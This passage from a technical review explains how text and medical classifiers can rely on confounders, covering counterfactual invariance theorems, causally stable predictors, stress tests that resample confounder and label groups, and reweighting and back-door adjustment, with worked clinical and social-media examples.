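*A Unified Causal View of Domain Invariant Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) extends the point to popular methods that learn representations meant to be invariant across sources of data. Each method enforces the condition that suits a particular causal structure, so Wang and Veitch recommend choosing the method that fits the task's causal structure.

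### What invariance guarantees elsewhere

Theorem 3.2 tells us which condition to impose, but doesn't say how well the resulting predictor will do elsewhere. Veitch and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 covers this for places that are "causally compatible" with the training data. Such places have the same causal graph and the same $P(Y)$, and they differ only in the distribution of the common cause or in the rule for selection. The theorem concerns the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest risk in training, where the loss is squared error or cross-entropy (another name for log loss). At every compatible place, this predictor also has the lowest risk of all counterfactually invariant predictors. The result holds in any of three situations:

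- The task is anti-causal.
- The task is causal-direction with selection but no common cause, and the association is purely spurious.
- The task is causal-direction with a common cause but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the effects of $X_C^{\perp}$ and U on Y add up without interacting.

The proof is short. Under either loss, the best predictor that uses only $X_C^{\perp}$ is the expected label given $X_C^{\perp}$, so one has to show that this expectation is the same everywhere. In an anti-causal task, $P(X_C^{\perp} \mid Y)$ doesn't change and $P(Y)$ is fixed, so Bayes' rule gives the same answer at every site. The argument for selection is much the same. With a common cause, additivity gives

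$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_C^{\perp}] = g(X_C^{\perp}) + \mathbb{E}[\tilde{g}(U)]$$

where g and $\tilde{g}$ are the contributions of the text and the common cause. The last term is only a constant, and keeping $P(Y)$ fixed keeps it the same.

Additivity is the assumption most likely to fail. If detail made book reviews more helpful and shoe reviews less so, the relation between detail and votes would change with the share of book reviews. A classifier trained on the old mix could not learn the new relation.

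Tan and colleagues prove a related result in which the risk itself stays constant when $P(Y \mid C)$ changes but $P(Y)$ does not. For causal-direction tasks, they also assume that changing C would not change the label, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of C as a cause of both X and Y. They then impose independence given Y in training, which by Theorem 3.2 suits anti-causal tasks but not causal-direction tasks with a common cause.

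Theorem 4.2 compares counterfactually invariant predictors only with each other. Veitch and colleagues show that a predictor outside this class can do better in the worst case. Suppose the only input is a mark that appears exactly when C and Y are both 1, so any case with the mark has label 1. The mark would vanish if C were 0, so a counterfactually invariant predictor cannot use it and has to give every case the same probability. A predictor that used the mark would do better at every site.

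The problem goes away if the association is purely spurious and every value of C occurs with at least two different labels. The best counterfactually invariant predictor then also has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors. This is because any predictor that gains from traces of C at one place must gain on particular combinations of C and Y. Selecting cases with the same values of C but other labels creates a compatible place where it loses.

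### Unstable edges

Counterfactual invariance protects only against changes in the association between C and Y. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, let the modeller mark any arrow in the graph as unstable. An arrow is unstable if its strength may change or if the whole mechanism of the variable it points to may change.

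Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, retell a medical example from Caruana and colleagues (2015) that shows why a single arrow in a causal graph can matter. A model learnt from hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia, and its purpose was to help decide which new patients to admit. It learnt that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. Someone using the model for admissions might therefore send new patients with asthma home.

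The relevant path is asthma → intensive care → death, and its first arrow is unstable because it depends on the hospital's policy. The data did not record intensive care, so the path was open and the model relied on it. Adding intensive care as an input closes the path, so the probability of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care does not depend on the policy. The model could then estimate how likely an asthmatic patient is to die without intensive care, if the data include enough asthmatic patients who didn't receive it.

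Subbaswamy and colleagues (2022) state this as a general theorem. The distribution of Y given the chosen inputs is stable if the mechanism that generates Y is stable and no open path between those inputs and Y contains an unstable arrow.

The requirement about Y's mechanism should be read broadly. Suppose we remove asthma from the inputs and still don't record intensive care. If asthma is unrelated to the remaining inputs, none of them has an unstable path to death, and the effect of intensive care on survival is unchanged. But if the hospital stopped sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, more of them would die, and the death rate among all pneumonia patients would rise. A selection diagram shows this problem, because the path from the policy to intensive care to death is open.

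### Conditioning, intervening and counterfactuals

Dropping inputs is an imprecise way to remove an unstable arrow. Subbaswamy and colleagues arrange the alternatives in three levels, by how precisely they can remove one. They illustrate the levels with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from vital signs, demographic data and a laboratory test. The arrow from sepsis to the decision to order the test is unstable because hospitals have different ordering habits. Such habits can be very informative. For 68% of the laboratory tests in an earlier study that they cite, the timing of the order predicted death within three years better than the result did.

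| Level | What it does to the graph | In the sepsis model | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditioning | Closes unstable paths by the choice of inputs | Leaves out the test result and whether a doctor ordered the test | Training data only |
| 2. Intervening | Removes every arrow into a variable | Uses the test result, but draws no conclusion from the decision to order | A formula for the intervention in terms of the training distribution, which may not exist |
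| 3. Counterfactuals | Removes or replaces a single arrow | Trains as if doctors ordered tests under a different policy | Usually assumptions about the form of the mechanisms |

The lung-cancer tool shows how intervening works. The notation do(aspirin) means that one treats aspirin use as if someone had set it from outside, so that it reveals nothing about smoking. For the graph above,

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{pain}, do(\text{aspirin})) \propto P(\text{cancer})\, P(\text{pain} \mid \text{cancer}, \text{aspirin})$$

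An ordinary classifier would in effect use P(cancer | aspirin) as the first factor, which depends on who gets aspirin. Suppose 2% of all patients have lung cancer, but 5% of aspirin users do, and that among aspirin users, 60% of those with cancer have chest pain, compared with 10% of the others. For an aspirin user with chest pain, the ordinary classifier gives a 24% probability of cancer and the formula gives 11%. The 24% figure is right at the training hospital, but 11% would be right at a hospital that prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking. Conditioning alone could give only the average risk of 2% as a stable prediction, whereas intervening lets the classifier also use the stable information in the symptom.

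Every stable predictor at one level also has a form at the next, so if none exists at level 3, none exists at levels 1 and 2 either. Failure at level 1 does not rule out success at a higher level. For level 2, an algorithm finds a stable predictor whenever one exists. Level 3 is the hardest to justify. Even an experiment can't confirm some counterfactual claims, because nobody can give the same patient two values of a variable at once. Subbaswamy and colleagues place Veitch and colleagues' method at this level.

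More precision can also lower the worst-case risk. If the mechanism of only one variable can shift, the level 2 predictor is the best predictor for an imaginary hospital where that variable is uniformly distributed regardless of the values of its causes, but this may not be the hardest hospital to predict for. For a bounded loss such as the Brier score, a level 3 predictor trained as if its data came from the hardest hospital has the lowest worst-case risk.

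Subbaswamy and colleagues tested this on 278,947 visits to their own hospital, 2.3% of which involved sepsis. They reweighted the patients in the test set to imitate a hundred hospitals with different habits of ordering tests. The level 3 model had the best worst-case Brier score, but it was only slightly better than that of the level 2 model, which may do better on average. Under log loss, which is unbounded, the level 3 model did worse of the two. It seems doubtful that the extra assumptions were worth making here.

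### What the independence conditions can't show

The conditions in Theorem 3.2 are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how large the gap is with an example in which C and the prediction are both binary. Each individual's prediction can respond to C in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, equal to C, or the opposite of C. Suppose the prediction is 1 half the time for each value of C, so it is independent of C. It could be that half the individuals always get 0 and half always get 1, in which case changing C would change no predictions. It could also be that half get C and half get its opposite, in which case changing C would change every prediction. The observed data are the same in both cases, and in every mixture of the two.

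They prove that no set of independence conditions guarantees that a non-constant classifier is counterfactually invariant, or even sets a lower limit on the share of predictions that would stay the same if C changed. They also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can only use inputs that C does not affect, so it must be constant if C affects every input.

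Whether conditional independence is enough depends on the aim. In an anti-causal task, error rates stay stable if the predictions are independent of C given Y, even if changing C would change some individuals' predictions. That is enough for a hospital that wants the same performance at a second site with the same $P(Y)$. But if the hospital promises a patient that her result would have been the same had she been a man, it can't use an independence test to show that this is true. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In their experiments, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to direct edits of the text, which is encouraging but is evidence only about those texts and edits.

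### When the graph is uncertain

All of these results take the graph as given, and a small mistake in it can lead to the opposite choice of invariance. Reversing one arrow can turn a chain into a collider, so that conditioning on the middle variable opens the path instead of blocking it. The type of data does not always show whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. The text of a review is an effect of the reviewer's star rating but a cause of other readers' votes. A chest X-ray is an effect of pneumonia, but if the label is a radiologist's reading of that X-ray, the image is a cause of the label. Knowing who produced the label and what they were looking at helps determine the direction.

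Veitch and colleagues' graphs also assume that no common cause links C to $X_C^{\perp}$. If one does, enforcing the independence conditions discards more information than necessary.

Algorithms can learn part of a causal graph from data by testing which variables are independent given which others, but they usually end up with a set of graphs that imply the same independences. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe two ways to proceed. The first is to fit, for each graph in the set, a predictor that would be stable if that graph were correct. Only data from a new environment can then show which predictor is stable. The second is to look for a single predictor that is stable under every graph. This is safer, but such a predictor may not exist or may have to ignore most of the inputs.

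*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) considers the common situation in which one can establish only a few arrows in the causal graph and has only a partial idea of what may shift. Full knowledge of the graph and the shift would determine a single set of inputs to use, but here multiple candidate sets remain because both are partly uncertain.

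## Stress-testing a classifier over a range of shifts

A causal graph can give reasons to expect a classifier to be stable, but the graph may be wrong, and training may not produce the invariance its designers wanted. A stress test measures how a classifier's performance changes with $P(C, Y)$. The classifier itself needs only X, but the tester also needs records of C and Y. The steps are:

1. Hold out examples with known C and Y, and keep them out of training and tuning. If a patient has several records, keep them all on the same side of the split.
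2. Choose a series of joint distributions $P(C, Y)$, including the one in the training data.
3. For each distribution, draw held-out examples at random from the four groups in the right proportions. Leave every input and label as it is.
4. Run the classifier on each sample and measure its performance.
5. Plot performance against the size of the shift.

Random draws within a group leave $P(X \mid C, Y)$ unchanged, so only the mix of groups differs between samples.

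### Changing one thing at a time

Landeiro and Culotta vary only $b = P(Y = 1 \mid C = 1)$ and hold $P(Y)$ and $P(C)$ fixed, so $b$ alone determines the share of every group.

They illustrate this with 100 Twitter users, 25 for each combination of gender and city. Suppose we want 30% of the men to be New Yorkers in training and 90% in testing, with men and New Yorkers each making up half of both samples. The training sample must then be 15% men from New York, 35% men from Los Angeles, 35% women from New York and 15% women from Los Angeles. Since no group has more than 25 users, this sample can include only about 71 users. The test sample can include only about 56, of whom about three are men from Los Angeles and three are women from New York. The main statistical difficulty with stress tests is that strong associations leave some groups nearly empty.

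In their real experiments, Landeiro and Culotta drew the training and test samples from separate pools and varied b from 0.1 to 0.9 in each. For each pair of b values, they averaged accuracy over five splits, then plotted the average against the correlation between C and Y in training minus the correlation in testing.

Different situations can fall at the same point on that axis. In the two-signal example, a classifier trained at 90% agreement follows B and is wrong half the time at 50% agreement. A classifier trained at 50% agreement follows A and is wrong 20% of the time at 10% agreement. The difference in correlation is 0.8 in both cases, so the plot would average the two error rates. Drawing one curve per training distribution, with the test distribution on the horizontal axis, is safer. A finished classifier has only one such curve, but comparing training methods requires retraining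 for each training distribution.

### Clinical notes from two hospitals

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, measure the association with a ratio:

$$\alpha = \frac{P(Y = 1 \mid C = 1)}{P(Y = 1 \mid C = 0)}$$

A value of 1 means that C and Y are unrelated. In the smoking example, with C = 1 for women, $\alpha$ falls from 1.8 in training to 0.2 in testing. If $P(C)$ and $P(Y)$ are fixed, $\alpha$ determines the whole joint distribution, because

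$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = 0) = \frac{P(Y = 1)}{1 - P(C = 1) + \alpha\, P(C = 1)}$$

When both variables are balanced, C and Y agree in a fraction $\alpha/(1 + \alpha)$ of cases, so $\alpha = 9$ means 90% agreement and $\alpha = 1/9$ means 10%.

The task was to detect documented drug abuse in the social-history sections of clinical notes, and the confounder C was the source of the note. The University of Washington supplied 2,528 notes on chronic-pain patients, 41.1% of them positive. MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, supplied 1,877 notes on intensive-care patients, 19.8% of them positive. The difference in rates probably reflects how people chose notes for the dataset more than how common drug abuse was at each site.

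Ding and colleagues trained on 2,000 notes, with 50% positives among the Washington notes and 20% among the MIMIC notes, which gives $\alpha = 0.4$ when C = 1 stands for MIMIC. They tested on 500 other notes. The share of MIMIC notes ranged from 10% to 90%, and the test $\alpha$ from 0 to 10. No note could appear twice in the same setting, which ruled out many combinations. With 90% MIMIC notes, for instance, they would have needed 2,250 of them for training and testing together. They ran each of the 1,287 feasible settings five times.

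If half the notes come from each site, the test set always has 175 positives. At $\alpha = 0.4$, 125 of these come from Washington and 50 from MIMIC. At $\alpha = 10$, about 16 come from Washington and 159 from MIMIC.

The classifiers were scored by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positives that the classifier flags. An ordinary logistic regression on the words in each note scored between 0.87 and 0.95, depending on the setting. With back-door adjustment, which uses records of C in training, the range narrowed to 0.90–0.94. The ordinary model was better by 0.01 to 0.02 when $\alpha$ was small, and worse by 0.02 to 0.04 when it was large. This makes sense because lowering $\alpha$ below 0.4 strengthens the association the model learnt in training, while raising it weakens and then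 reverses it.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn that AUPRC depends on how common positives are in their paper on *meval*, a toolbox for comparing performance across groups. Ding and colleagues kept the proportion of positives, $P(Y)$, the same in training and testing, but it was 41% when 30% of the notes came from MIMIC and 32% when 60% did. AUPRC scores are therefore comparable along one curve, but less so between curves for different MIMIC shares.

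### The slope as a robustness score

In a follow-up paper, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, reduced each curve to a single number. They fitted a straight line to the performance s:

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta \log \alpha_{\text{test}}$$

The closer $\beta$ is to zero, the more robust the classifier. The spacing of the test values also changed. The earlier grid had equal steps of 0.05, so 180 of its values lay above 1 and only 20 below. The new grid used reciprocal pairs, such as 1/4 and 4, which are equally far from 1 on a log scale.

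On the clinical notes, with 48% positives and $\alpha = 0.33$ in training, the slope was −0.024 for a model using individual words and −0.044 for one using Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. If the logarithm is to base 10, a slope of −0.044 means that AUPRC falls by 0.044 for each tenfold rise in $\alpha$. Back-door adjustment changed the slopes to −0.001 and −0.012. When training used $\alpha = 3$ instead, most slopes were positive, so only the slope's absolute value matters.

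A poor classifier can also have a flat line. *When Prompts Interact* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of adapting the language model GPT-2 to a task while removing the influence of C. On a dataset of online comments, with $\alpha = 0.2$ in training, one method had an absolute slope of only 0.029, but its average AUPRC was 0.55. Half the test examples were positive, so random scores would have got about 0.5. Another method had a steeper slope, 0.073, but most people would prefer it because its average AUPRC was 0.85. The paper therefore also reports the area under the shift curve, which is the average performance over the tested range of $\log \alpha$.

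The slope also depends on the range of $\alpha$, because error is linear in the group shares and so generally not linear in $\log \alpha$. With balanced variables, a classifier that follows signal B has an accuracy of $0.05 + 0.9\,\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which flattens at both ends when plotted against $\log \alpha$. A line fitted to its accuracy at $\alpha$ = 1/3, 1 and 3 has a slope of 0.47. Adding the points 1/9 and 9 lowers the slope to 0.40 for the same classifier. Slopes are therefore comparable only if they use the same performance measure and the same values of $\alpha$.

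### Computing the curve from four group errors

For error rates and other average losses, there is no need to resample at all, because the expected error on any mix follows from the four group errors. Suppose a hospital holds out 1,000 patients, with $\alpha = 9$:

| Group | Patients | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0, Y = 0 | 460 | 23 | 5% | 3–7% |
| C = 1, Y = 0 | 140 | 28 | 20% | 14–27% |
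| C = 0, Y = 1 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 18–45% |
| C = 1, Y = 1 | 360 | 36 | 10% | 7–14% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions that Sutariya and Petersen also use. If $\hat{e}(c, y)$ is the estimated error in a group and n(c, y) is its size, the standard error of the estimated risk on a mix q is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_{c,y} q(c,y)^2\, \frac{\hat{e}(c,y)\,(1 - \hat{e}(c,y))}{n(c,y)}}$$

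and a rough 95% margin is 1.96 times this. Keeping $P(Y = 1)$ at 40% and $P(C = 1)$ at 50% gives the following results.

| $\alpha$ | Expected error | Margin (percentage points) | Share of the variance due to the group of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (as held out) | 9.9% | ±1.8 | 10% |
| 1 | 15.5% | ±3.6 | 63% |
| 1/9 | 21.1% | ±6.0 | 74% |

The 40 sick patients with C = 0 make up only 4% of the original mix, so they hardly matter there. At $\alpha = 1/9$ they make up 36%, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing their error rate. Another 40 patients in this group would cut the margin from 6.0 to about 4.7 points. Doubling the other three groups would take 960 more patients and cut the margin only to about 5.6 points.

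It is therefore useful to collect test data by group. Sutariya and Petersen did something similar for chest X-rays, sampling 35 positive cases of each label from each of five racial groups, or all the cases they had if there were fewer than 35.

Resampling uses the data less efficiently. Without repeating anyone, the largest sample with $\alpha = 1/9$ has only 111 patients, and its margin is about 7.4 points. Averaging over many draws recovers the lost precision, but the spread between draws is a poor guide to the uncertainty. Every full-sized draw contains the same 40 patients, so the spread does not reflect how typical those 40 are. Ding and colleagues' confidence bands, based on five runs per setting, have a similar limitation. They reflect the choice of notes from the pool and the retraining, but do not fully reflect the pool's limited size.

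The formula does not apply to AUROC or AUPRC because neither is an average over cases. One can instead weight each held-out case by its group's target share divided by the group's size, then calculate either measure from the weighted cases. Repeating the calculation on bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement within each group, gives an interval.

### How many cases are enough

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 83.5% to 98.6% for an accuracy of 95% measured on 40 cases, and 92.4% to 96.7% for the same accuracy on 400 cases. Both intervals assume independent cases, so they are too narrow if the same person appears several times. Resampling people instead of records corrects this.

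The sample size needed for reliable intervals depends on factors such as the performance measure. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) examined 24 tasks and found that it ranged from a few dozen to several thousand cases.

The rough margins above use a normal approximation, which is least accurate in the rarest groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that intervals of this kind contained the true value less often than they should. In the extreme case of a group of ten patients with no errors, the approximation gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval extends to 28%.

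Reporting the worst of many groups also tends to overstate that group's error, because a group can rank worst partly by chance. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox corrects its significance tests for the number of groups and lets users set a minimum group size.

### Choosing a plausible range

Extreme values of $\alpha$ are easy to calculate but may never occur in practice. Landeiro and Culotta measured how far the association shifts naturally, using tweets by members of the US Congress. The label was the member's party, and C was whether the tweet concerned healthcare. They trained on four-week periods in late 2013 and tested on periods from January 2014 to August 2016. The difference in correlation ranged from −0.1 to 0.4, compared with −1.6 to 1.6 in their artificial tests on tweets. Even so, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of ordinary logistic regression fell from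 0.785 with no shift to 0.64 at a difference of 0.4. Part of that fall may be due to changes over time in the topics and vocabulary of political tweets.

A tester can also limit the size of the shift and look for the worst case within that limit, instead of choosing values of $\alpha$. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) gives a method for this. The tester chooses which variables must keep the same distribution, which may shift, and what share of the data to keep. The method then estimates the loss on the worst subset of that size. If the distribution of Y stays fixed, C may shift, and the share is one half, no group can become more than twice as common within its label. For the 1,000 patients above, the error would then be at most 12.8%, compared with 24% if $P(C \mid Y)$ could change without limit.

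One check of the method used a model that diagnoses sepsis. Doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients at hospital A, where the test data came from, and for 23% at hospital B. The method used only A's data to estimate the model's accuracy on the worst subset in which 23% of patients had the laboratory test. The model's real accuracy at B was close to this estimate. This is encouraging, but the check was fairly easy because the hospitals belong to the same network and have similar patients.

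The worst subset can also be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which the worst 20% of the data corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Someone who knows the setting should judge whether the worst case could happen.

### Why a classifier can pass and still fail

Testing shifts in only one direction can be misleading. If Ding and colleagues had tried only values of $\alpha$ below 0.4, the ordinary model would have looked better than the adjusted one. The direction of the association in training also matters. On the same two-site notes, one of the methods Sheng and colleagues compared had an AUPRC of 0.86 when trained at $\alpha = 0.2$ and tested at 5, but 0.58 when they swapped the two values. Tan and colleagues therefore advise simulating shifts in both directions.

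A flat curve is evidence of stability only for the variables that the tester varied, so the test can miss a classifier's reliance on a confounder that nobody recorded. Suppose a classifier follows signal B from the two-signal example, and B reveals which scanner took the image. The tester has records of patients' sex but not of the scanner, and sex and scanner are unrelated within each label. Resampling by sex then leaves the link between scanner and label unchanged, so the error stays at 14% for every value of $\alpha$. If that link later reversed, the error would be 86%.

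Even with good records, covering several confounders quickly becomes difficult, since two binary confounders and a binary label already make eight groups. Landeiro and Culotta tested on restaurant and business reviews with two confounders at once, but they could not create some combinations of shifts because the data contained too few suitable reviews.

Errors in the recorded values of C make the tested shifts smaller than they appear. Landeiro and Culotta guessed users' gender from their first names. If 10% of such guesses are wrong at random, a shift from 90% to 10% agreement between recorded gender and the label is only a shift from 82% to 18% for true gender.

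Resampling cannot produce a change in $P(X \mid C, Y)$. If a hospital adopts a new template for its notes, no selection of old notes will resemble the new ones. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria make the same point about using emergency-department data to predict a model's performance in intensive care, since some events occur only in intensive care. The group errors can also change in a causal-direction task with a common cause, as they do in the invented review task.

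Labelled cases from the new setting can reveal such a change, because they let us compare error rates within each group. In the example above, the classifier was wrong on 10% of sick patients with C = 1. If it is wrong on 25 of 100 such patients at a new hospital, a different mix of the four groups cannot explain the difference. The likely causes are a change in the inputs or in how doctors assign the label, or an unrecorded variable whose distribution differs within the group.

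## Training when the confounder is recorded

If the training data include C, there are four main ways to make a classifier rely on it less. One can balance the groups, include C in the model and then average over it, penalise predictions that depend on C, or train on whichever group has the largest loss. All four use C only during training, so the finished classifier takes only X as input.

### Balancing the groups

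In the two-signal example, signal A matches Y 80% of the time, signal B matches C 95% of the time, and C agrees with Y in 90% of the training data. B is worth following only because of that agreement. Balancing removes the agreement by giving each training example a weight:

$$w(c, y) = \frac{P(c)\,P(y)}{P(c, y)}$$

This is the share that the group would have if C and Y were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. One then minimises the weighted average loss:

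$$\hat{R}_w(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(c_i, y_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Multiplying the training distribution by $w$ gives $P(X \mid C, Y)\,P(C)\,P(Y)$. This makes $C$ and $Y$ independent and leaves $P(C)$, $P(Y)$ and the distribution of inputs within each group unchanged.

In the example, the two groups where C and Y agree each make up 45% of the data, and the other two each make up 5%. Each group would make up 25% if C and Y were unrelated, so the weights are 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 for the first two groups and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the other two. In the weighted data, B matches Y half the time, so the best classifier follows A and has an error rate of 20% in every group.

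The price is precision, which the effective sample size measures:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Out of 1,000 examples, the 100 in the rare groups carry half the total weight, so a weighted average is only about as precise as an ordinary average over 360 examples, or 36% of the data.

Subsampling is simpler. It randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, and training then proceeds as usual. This keeps 20% of the data in the two-signal example, but it can keep much less in practice. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the group sizes for CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and sex is the confounder. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so four equal groups contain 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the data.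 Equal groups also raise the share of blond people from 15% to 50%, which distorts the classifier's probabilities unless one recalibrates them. But the groups don't have to be equal for the label and confounder to be independent. Removing the link between sex and hair colour while keeping the original shares of each would leave about 22,000 images.

Both versions of balancing need examples from every group. The speeches from the 36th Canadian Parliament include none by opposition Liberals, so the weight for that group would have zero in its denominator. The argument for balancing also assumes that $P(X \mid C, Y)$ is fixed, which rules out causal-direction tasks with a common cause. A classifier trained on perfectly balanced groups may still use traces of C.

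### Back-door adjustment

Back-door adjustment comes from causal inference, where researchers use it to estimate the effect of X on Y without an experiment. Landeiro and Culotta turned it into a way of making predictions:

$$p_{\text{adj}}(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

It takes four steps:

1. Add C to the inputs and fit a model of $p(y \mid x, c)$, such as a logistic regression.
2. Calculate P(c), the share of training examples with each value of C.
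3. For a new case, whose C is unknown, calculate $p(y \mid x, c)$ for every possible value of C.
4. Average the results, using P(c) as weights.

An ordinary prediction is also an average of $p(y \mid x, c)$, but its weights are $P(c \mid x)$. In effect, an ordinary classifier estimates C from the inputs and uses that estimate to predict Y. Replacing $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(c)$ removes the estimation step.

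In causal inference, the formula gives the effect of X on Y if C is not an effect of X and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. Landeiro and Culotta do not claim that their classifiers estimate a causal effect, since using a word would not plausibly cause somebody to live in New York.

In the two-signal example, B adds nothing once C is known. The fitted probabilities that Y = 1 therefore depend only on A and C:

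| | C = 1 | C = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| A = 0 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the adjusted classifier follows A whatever B is, so its error rate is 20% in every group.

But the adjusted probabilities are too close to 0.5. The classifier gives 0.64 to a prediction that is right 80% of the time when the labels are balanced, because $p(y \mid x, c)$ still reflects the link between C and Y in the training data. Its log loss is 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a classifier trained on weighted data. This distortion can also change the predicted labels. Suppose C = 1 in 75% of the training data instead of 50%, with the same link between C and Y. The adjusted probability is then 0.81 when A = 1 and 0.53 when A = 0, so a cut-off at 0.5 labels every case 1. The cases are still ranked correctly, and choosing the cut-off on held-out data can fix the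 labels.

### Making the adjustment stronger

Adding C as an input to Landeiro and Culotta's logistic regression can change the model considerably, even though it may already use 22,000 words as inputs, because they train it with an L2 penalty. This penalty is a term added to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, and it discourages the model from giving any input more weight than it needs. If a few inputs predict the label very well, the coefficients of related but weaker inputs stay small. This effect is usually a nuisance. For example, an early self-driving system relied so heavily on a ditch beside the training road that it drove poorly where there was no ditch. Landeiro and Culotta use the effect deliberately, by making C the strong input that keeps the coefficients of gender-related words small.

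The method adds two columns to the data. The first equals v when C = 0, the second equals v when C = 1, and each is zero otherwise. A coefficient θ on the nonzero column adds θv to the model's log-odds, so a larger v achieves the same effect with a smaller coefficient, and the penalty for that effect is proportional to 1/v². In the two-signal example, C should move the log-odds by about 2.2 in either direction. This takes coefficients of ±2.2 when v = 1 but only ±0.22 when v = 10, at a hundredth of the penalty. The model then incurs a smaller penalty for expressing the link between gender and city through these columns than through words that men and women use at different rates.

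The fitted coefficients show this. In the task of telling New Yorkers from Los Angeles residents, the coefficients of words such as "makeup" and "bestie" were close to zero when v was 10, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight. As the link between gender and city grew stronger, the number of words whose coefficient had the wrong sign stayed roughly constant, unlike with ordinary logistic regression.

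Under large shifts, accuracy on this task was about 15 percentage points higher at v = 10 than at v = 0.1, and larger values brought little further gain. Landeiro and Culotta also give an automatic way to choose v. One resamples the training data into many pairs of tuning and validation sets with different links between C and Y, fits a model for each candidate v, and picks

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_v \left[\mu(F1_v) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\sigma(F1_v)\right]$$

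Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the F1 score over the validation sets. A small λ gives more weight to stability. On the Twitter data, the default λ = 1 led to v = 10, a large λ led to v = 5, and a λ near zero led to v = 50.

### How well back-door adjustment worked

Landeiro and Culotta compared the adjustment with ordinary logistic regression, subsampling and two other methods. On the Twitter data, the adjustment with v = 10 and subsampling did best whenever the correlation between gender and city differed by at least 0.6 between training and testing. Both were about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression and about 15 points more accurate than the adjustment with v = 1. When the correlation did not change, the stronger adjustment (v = 10) lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points.

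One of the other methods, matching, pairs each user with someone of the same gender from the other city and trains the classifier to tell the two apart. It did about as badly as ordinary logistic regression under large shifts, which is surprising because gender can't help to distinguish two people of the same gender. The remaining method predicted city and gender jointly, then added up the probabilities over gender, and was up to 30 points worse than the best methods. Landeiro and Culotta blame the difficulty of learning four classes from limited data. A more basic problem is that summing $p(y, c \mid x)$ over c just gives the ordinary prediction $p(y \mid x)$, so there was no reason to expect the result to be stable.

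On IMDb film reviews, the label was whether a review was positive and the confounder was whether it was about a horror film. The adjustment was again the most stable method, but subsampling was about ten points less accurate than the others. Only 18% of the films were horror films and only 5% of the positive reviews were about them, so balancing discarded most of the data. Across the two datasets, the adjustment with v = 10 was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression at 19 levels of shift, with no clear difference at 5. It was significantly worse at 8, where the training and test data were similar.

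Landeiro and Culotta also tested natural shifts. For the Canadian Parliament, they began with speeches from the 36th Parliament, where C and Y coincide, and added examples from the 39th, after the change of government. They tested on other members of the 39th. With five new examples, subsampling was 5 to 15 points ahead of the other methods, although it could use at most two examples per group, or eight in total. Back-door adjustment does badly at this stage because a model can attribute almost all of the difference between the parties to C. It overtook subsampling once there were 58 new examples and finished about one point ahead.

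The US Congress data contained 977,000 tweets by 520 members, and no member appeared in both the training and test sets. The adjusted model was about as good as ordinary logistic regression when there was no shift, and its F1 score was about 8 points higher at the largest natural shift. These results are more persuasive than those from the artificial tests because nobody chose the size of the shift.

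The benefit also depends on how one represents the text. Ding and colleagues found that adjustment flattened the performance curve on the clinical notes considerably for Sentence-BERT but relatively little for Llama 2, a larger language model whose curve was already flatter. They suggest that logistic regression may be a poor match for the lists of numbers that such models produce.

### Several confounders

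With several confounders, the sum runs over every combination of their values. Counting how often each combination occurs gives an estimate of P(c), but this needs examples of every combination. Multiplying the confounders' separate probabilities needs less data but assumes that the confounders are independent of each other. Landeiro and Culotta's third option, a product of factors for pairs of confounders, is a compromise between the two.

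They counted combinations in a test of classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative. When the confounders were the type of business and its location (Wisconsin or Scotland), adjustment raised the F1 score by up to 15% under large shifts and never lowered it by more than 2%. When the confounders were the type of business and the reviewer's gender, adjustment helped by up to 20% under shifts in business type but did slightly worse than ordinary logistic regression under shifts in gender.

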